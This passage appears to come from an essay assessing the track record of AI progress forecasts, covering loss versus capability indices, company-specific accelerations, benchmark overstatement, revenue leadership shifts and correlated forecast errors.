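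Capability can also rise without a matching fall in loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward successful answers. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not capture that later stage. Between 2023 and late 2025, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed while their capabilities improved greatly, so a forecaster relying on loss would have missed most of the progress.

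In 2026 the mismatch went the other way, with a break in loss but no matching break in two capability indices, ECI and MCI, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer output, which loss does not measure.

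Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate and that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment.

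These reports are compatible, since one company's index can rise steadily while another company's loss falls suddenly. But a forecaster who assumes that OpenAI's new rate applies to capability everywhere would get a much earlier date for automated research than one who extends Google DeepMind's line.

Differences between companies may also explain some earlier breaks in the trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly only in late 2025. Each company led the field after its own speed-up, so a chart of the best available models can appear to accelerate twice although each company accelerated once. On this reading, Anthropic's recent speed-up may be a late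 version of OpenAI's, and much less of it would be due to AI doing research.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in 2024 on three of four measures. The fourth was an index of programming tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Developers had not focused their training on tasks of that kind.

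The gap between tests and ordinary work may be larger still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizons derived from capability scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. AI 2027's original curve is more than 110 times either company's figure. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is about 20 months of progress and a 110-fold gap is a little over two years.

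Some of this gap may come from the conversion. Naam puts the best model's horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, while Todd thought in October that models were on track to reach 6 hours by the end of the year. Work inside a company is also messier than a test with a clear right answer. Naam's comparison is therefore better evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work than that forecasters misjudged the benchmarks. But revenue grew faster than nearly everyone predicted, which is hard to explain if AI was much less useful than they thought.

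In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report that progress is fast but becoming harder to measure. As tests become less reliable, forecasters will find it harder to tell a wrong forecast from a wrong measurement.

### Forecasts of who would lead

The record of outcome forecasts is thinner, but it includes some large misses. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 and Anthropic's was about $0.9 billion. By September 2026, Todd reports, Anthropic was the largest AI company by revenue, at around $65 billion a year. A simple forecast that the leader would stay ahead would have been wrong, though it would have seemed safe at the end of 2024.

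At the industry's 2025 rate of revenue growth, a sixfold lead represents only about 14 months of growth. This fits the earlier finding that a given lead protects a company less when everything is growing quickly. Anthropic's faster growth over two years is enough to explain the reversal without chaos, and a forecaster who had modelled the two companies separately might have given the reversal a reasonable chance.

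AI 2027 made the leading company a fictional one, OpenBrain, and predicted that its rivals would be three to nine months behind. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the real gap between the top American companies was zero to two months. The scenario's date for transformative AI could still be right despite this error, but its account of what a dominant company would do with its lead depends on a company having such a lead.

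*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, also had mixed results. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. That depended on what particular companies, many of them Chinese, would choose to publish, which nobody could have predicted from trends in computing power.

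### Selection, wording and shared surprises

The success rate of AI forecasts depends heavily on who chooses which ones to count. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public claims and finds that only one of the five it could settle came true. Bold claims attract attention partly because they are unlikely, so a list of them will make forecasters look worse than they are.

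Neither success rate measures skill. Someone who predicts ten things that each have an even chance of happening should expect five hits, while nine hits out of ten near-certainties is a poor result. Without probabilities or a baseline, nobody can tell whether a score of 48 per cent is poor or about what to expect.

Even careful researchers can misinterpret answers to a forecasting question because of its wording. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after a reader found such an error, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. One question had asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge the pace of progress. The report had treated their answers as ordinary probabilities of what would happen, which can differ a good deal from forecasts of what other people will say.

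The hardest problem is that the tests are not independent. If ten unbiased forecasts err independently, the chance that all ten are too low is about 1 in 1,000. If a single event, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can push all ten results up together, the chance is closer to 1 in 2. Most of the underestimates in the LEAP results concern the same 18 months and the same few companies, so they may reflect only one or two surprises.

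Agreement between different measures can be misleading for a similar reason. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on what to plot on the y-axis of AI progress charts, points out that researchers design benchmarks in response to the models they want to test. The 2024 acceleration in both time horizons and Epoch's capability index might therefore come from a flaw the two measures share, in which case the index would not confirm the acceleration in time horizons.

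Within these limits, the record suggests that past errors came much more from wrong growth rates and wrong models than from chaos. Underestimates were common and often occurred together, and forecasters could usually name a trend they had discounted or a connection they had missed. Revenue forecasts were off by large factors but only by a matter of months, as expected when growth is fast. Forecasts about mathematics were off by years, which fast growth alone cannot explain.

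None of this rules out chaos. To detect it, researchers would need forecasts of many separate quantities at many lead times, to see whether errors scatter evenly and level off. Nearly all the scored forecasts look one to three years ahead, and many concern benchmarks, where errors shrink as scores approach the maximum, for reasons unrelated to chaos. LEAP has begun to collect some of the missing data. Its eighth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, repeated for the first time a question from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. If LEAP keeps repeating questions, its data will eventually show how quickly forecasts of the same event improve as the date approaches.
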